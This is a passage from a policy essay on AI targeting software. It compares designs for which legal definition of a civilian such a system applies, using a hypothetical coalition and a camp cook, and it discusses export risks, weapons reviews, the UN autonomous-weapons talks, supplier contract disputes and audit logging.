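Under a third design, the machine marks a person only if every user's rules allow the attack. Those rules include customary law and each state's treaties and official instructions. Northland's rules protect the cook, so the machine doesn't mark her for either army.

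This suits a coalition because the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not generally require them. Southland can therefore spare the cook without breaking any rule, and Northland avoids the risk of breaking one by helping to kill her. Armies already accept tighter limits than the law requires in their rules of engagement, so Southland could agree to this as a policy without changing its view of the law.

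This approach leaves some people whom Southland considers lawful targets off the list, and some of them may later help to kill its soldiers. The armed group could also learn which jobs are safe and move people into them. A new coalition partner with an unusually strict reading would shrink the list for everybody, giving the others a reason to exclude that partner or stop sharing the machine. Comparing only rules that bind a user helps somewhat, since it excludes the opinions of scholars and campaigners.

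The developers also have to avoid combining the most protective parts of different readings. A machine that combined the Israeli Supreme Court's broad definition of a civilian with the ICRC's narrow test of direct participation would protect a full-time fighter between attacks, a result that both the court and the ICRC reject. The machine should therefore apply each reading in full to determine whether it permits an attack on this person now, and only then compare the results.

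### A lawyer for the disputed cases

The fourth design lets the machine sort people whose status is the same under every reading. Everyone else, including the cook, goes to a human with legal advice for discussion instead of getting a number. A lawyer can ask for better evidence, notice an unusual fact and explain a decision to a superior.

If a machine flags 1,000 people a day and 150 of them are in disputed categories, then at two hours a case the army needs 300 hours of legal work a day, or 38 lawyers on eight-hour shifts. With only one lawyer, each case gets just over three minutes. An army that adopts this design therefore has to limit referrals to the number its staff can examine, and treat any unexamined case as a refusal.

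Referral also depends on the machine detecting that a case is disputed. If the file lists the cook only as "camp member 87", the software has no basis for referring her case. The data must include her job and the evidence for it.

In a coalition, the two armies must also agree whose lawyer decides. If it is the lawyer of whichever country has an aircraft nearby, whether the cook can be attacked depends on whose aircraft that is. A joint review in which either country can refuse would avoid this, but in disputed cases it would usually give the same result as the third design and take longer. During the review, though, Northland's lawyer might learn something that changes her mind, for example that the cook also carries ammunition to the fighters.

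### No machine classification of people

The fifth design starts from the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons. In a working paper for UN talks in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". It also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in character. A tank is one, unlike a school that becomes a military objective because fighters are using it.

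The ICRC's proposal concerns weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A ban on all software that classifies people for attack would also cover a machine that only gives an analyst a list. The reason for the wider ban is that a person's status often depends on facts that sensors can't record, and a hurried analyst may approve whatever is on the list. The wider ban would also remove the need to decide whose definition the software should apply.

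The humans who take over the job would still disagree about the cook, and they make mistakes too, as the analysts did in Kabul in 2021. A total ban would also remove software that could help, such as a program that warns an analyst that a suspect works at a hospital. An army could allow software to warn against a target but not to propose one. Even then, an analyst may take the lack of a warning as proof that someone is a fighter.

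Restricting a weapon to military objects doesn't protect everyone either. A weapon that attacks only ammunition trucks can kill the cook if she is riding in one, and people still have to weigh her possible death before the attack. A machine confined to military buildings can also hit a civilian one if the target records are wrong, as they were for the school in Minab.

The table assumes that the facts about the three people are correct and that there is no evidence of other activities.

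| Design | Fundraiser | Cook | Police officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User government's reading | Northland: not marked. Southland: not marked for raising money alone, but marked if he counts as a member | Northland: not marked. Southland: marked if the group has integrated her | Not marked for police work, unless a user treats the force as part of the armed group |
| ICRC's reading | Not marked | Not marked | Not marked |
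| Most protective binding reading | Not marked | Not marked | Not marked |
| Referral to a human | Referred if membership is disputed | Referred | Referred if the status of the force is disputed |
| No classification of people | No output | No output | No output |

A sound system would combine parts of these designs. When two armies share a machine, the best default is the most protective reading that binds either of them, because neither then has to break its own rules to use it. A lawyer should be able to review the facts in a disputed case. No weapon should act by itself on a classification of a person, because neither the default nor the lawyer could then prevent a mistake.

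### When another country buys the machine

Now suppose Northland sells the machine to Eastland, which is fighting separatists who run schools and clinics. Eastland's emergency law treats everyone on the separatists' payroll as a fighter. With the first design, once Eastland loads its definition, the machine starts to mark teachers and nurses as fighters.

The third design fails almost as badly. Northland and Southland are no longer users, so the comparison includes only Eastland's rules. Eastland is still bound by customary law, but if the developers let Eastland state what custom requires, the most protective reading will be Eastland's own. Northland could prevent this by making its own reading a permanent minimum in the software and a condition of the sale.

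The machine would nominally still use the ICRC's reading after the sale, but Eastland could retrain it with its own labels. Even if Eastland left the software alone, the patterns that identified fighters in the first war might identify people who are not fighters in the second. Referral works only if Eastland has legal advisers who are free to object. A machine that never classified people is the safest to export, because Eastland would have to build the missing function itself.

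The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids its parties to authorise a transfer if they know that the buyer would use the arms to attack civilians. But it covers only listed types of weapon, such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, and their ammunition and parts, so targeting software sold on its own may well fall outside it. The treaty also does not define "civilian", so Eastland could promise not to attack civilians but mean something different by the word than Northland understood.

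### What weapons reviews and US policy require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, buys or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers should pay attention to a machine that can apply an unlawful definition. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises humans is a means or method of warfare, but it probably should count if soldiers rely on it to choose whom to kill.

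An Article 36 review covers the Protocol and any other rule "applicable to" the state conducting it. Northland would therefore test the machine against its obligations as it understands them. Southland has no duty under Article 36, but it might conduct its own review, as the United States has done for new weapons since the 1970s. Both could approve the same machine for opposite reasons, Northland because the software spares the cook and Southland because an operator can change the setting. States need not publish their reviews, so neither would necessarily know what the other had approved.

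Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems that target only objects, such as incoming missiles. It does not forbid weapons that select people, and it does not settle whether a cook is a lawful target.

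*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Lundgren and Wood (2026), quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A machine that produces a list for human approval doesn't meet that definition, even if the human spends only 20 seconds on each name. The Pentagon's special review for autonomous weapons would therefore not cover much of the software in which a definition of "civilian" matters most, although ordinary legal duties still apply.

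Lundgren and Wood also describe a British definition from 2017 that limited autonomous systems to those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Britain could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suggest a broad basic definition, to which people can add details for different purposes. That is sensible for defining machines, but letting each user adapt the definition of a civilian is much riskier because the adaptations change who may be killed.

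A new chapter in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

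A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That describes current practice, while the new chapter is about the future. Moving humans from initiating attacks to monitoring them would make the choice of definition more important, because an attack on the cook would no longer need a person to start it. The machine's definition would take effect unless someone objected in time.

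A presidential memorandum later gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan called the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Even with a perfect definition of the weapon, the Pentagon would still have to specify which definition of a civilian the weapon should use.

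### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiaries. A group of government experts drafted possible elements of a new agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits attacks on civilians with lethal autonomous weapons but does not define a civilian, so each state could accept the prohibition and keep its own definition of the term.

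Some of the draft would still help. It calls for a human assessment of legal obligations and for measures against biased data. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should review a weapon again after any modification that significantly affects how it identifies targets. Switching from Northland's definition to Southland's would be such a modification, even if the code stayed the same.

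The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Earlier in the meeting, Russia had wanted to leave states to decide for themselves how humans control such weapons. In another UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards.

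In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) wanted to keep several elements of the draft that the experts considered at their last session, including a requirement that these weapons work in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. Traceability matters most when definitions conflict, because it could let an investigator find out which definition had led the weapon to its target.

Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiations on binding rules before the review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger text (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them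 (The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

The outcome doesn't rule out a treaty. The experts can recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But a binding treaty could leave Northland and Southland still disagreeing about the cook unless the negotiators also deal with disputed categories or ban autonomous attacks on people as the ICRC proposes.

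### The supplier and "any lawful use"

The company that makes the software may have views of its own. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations.

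On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or exploit. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces kept using Claude in it.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another statute while it considered the case. Both interim rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither court decided what "lawful" means in a targeting contract or who is a civilian.

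The Pentagon's side has serious arguments. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and its staff do not answer for the conduct of a war. If each supplier could impose its own definition, the cook's status might depend on which company sold the army its software. A company could also adopt a definition most people would find appalling, and a remote refusal during a battle could kill soldiers or the civilians they were protecting.

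A promise to use a product only lawfully adds very little if the customer alone decides what is lawful. Under such a contract, Southland could change its manual to count cooks as lawful targets, and the supplier's machine could begin marking them the next day. The promise still has some force, because courts and Congress can sometimes limit what a government does. But most attacks never reach a court, and the government may keep its legal reasoning secret.

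OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head, accepted use for all lawful purposes. The part of the contract it published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes department policy itself and was soon ordered to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. If the contract works as the company says, fixing the version of the rules that applies gives the supplier some protection without letting it write those rules.

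A supplier knows more than its customer about how often its model fails, and much less about military operations or the law of war. It therefore has good reason to refuse to sell a product for a task the product can't do reliably, which was a large part of Anthropic's argument about weapons. It has a weaker claim to decide whether an armed group's cook is a civilian. It can still decline the sale, state its limits beforehand, or require the customer to name the definition it will use. Any of these is better than a hidden rule in the software that the army discovers during an operation.

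### Law-following AI and the cook

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse seriously illegal orders. If a government replaced its officials with software that obeyed every order, it would lose the people who might have refused.

The proposal works well for an order to kill everyone in a village, because no respectable reading of the law allows it and soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. The cook's case is harder, because a machine instructed to follow the law must also be told whose reading of it to follow.

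A model that defers to the government's lawyers would have accepted the secret opinion on the drug boats, and it would refuse only what the government had already forbidden. If the developers let the model reach its own legal conclusions, a private company decides, through its training methods, a question on which governments disagree. The developers could also ask the model to predict what a court would rule, but Northland's courts and Southland's might rule differently, and there are few judgments on cooks to learn from. Asking it to predict whether the attackers would be punished would be worse, since that would make attacks look lawful wherever courts had no power.

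A model that gives a single probability can also mix up two kinds of uncertainty. A score of 60% might mean that the woman has a 60% chance of being a fighter, or that she is certainly a cook and the model estimates a 60% chance that a court would treat cooks as lawful targets. Another day of surveillance could help in the first case but not in the second, where her role is already known. The machine should report doubt about facts and disagreement about law separately, so that an intelligence analyst can assess the first and a lawyer the second.

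Law-following AI is therefore most useful for setting a minimum level of protection. If a person is protected under every reading that binds the users, the machine should refuse to mark that person, whoever gives the order. If the readings differ, it should apply the agreed default and show the disagreement. A user could still invent a new reading to create a disagreement, so someone other than the commander who wants the target should have to approve any new reading before it goes into the machine.

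### What builders and users should record

The people who build and use these systems should ensure that each definition has a named author with the authority to adopt it, such as a defence ministry's legal office. Otherwise, a data scientist working to a deadline may end up writing it. The definition should include worked examples, because labellers will interpret "member of the armed group" differently unless the examples show how to classify people such as cooks.

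Every change to the definition should produce a new version with a date and a reason, and any change that affects who can become a target should also get a legal review. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are right, a version history would show when the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative and who approved the change.

The machine should also log each time it applies a definition to a person. For the cook, the entry might look like this:

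| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed facts | Prepares food in the camp; takes the commander's orders; no weapons training seen |
| Confidence in those facts | 85%; analyst last checked two days ago |
| Northland definition, version 4 | Civilian; attack not allowed |
| Southland definition, version 7 | Member of the group; attack allowed |
| Machine's result | Disputed; not marked |
| Human decision | Name, time and reasons |

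An entry like this keeps the dispute visible, and totals should too. If a planned strike would kill three undisputed civilians and five camp staff, the commander should see "three, plus five disputed" rather than three or eight. The casualty report after the strike should use the same categories, so that Southland cannot reclassify the five as fighters in its count of the dead.

Keeping these records would take time, and an enemy that stole them could learn how the army identifies enemy members. Armies can keep the intelligence in an entry secret and still publish their definition, as the United States already does in its manual. A log also can't protect anyone if only the unit that carried out the attack can read or delete it. In the coalition, each partner should keep its own copy, so that Northland can find out what its intelligence helped Southland do.
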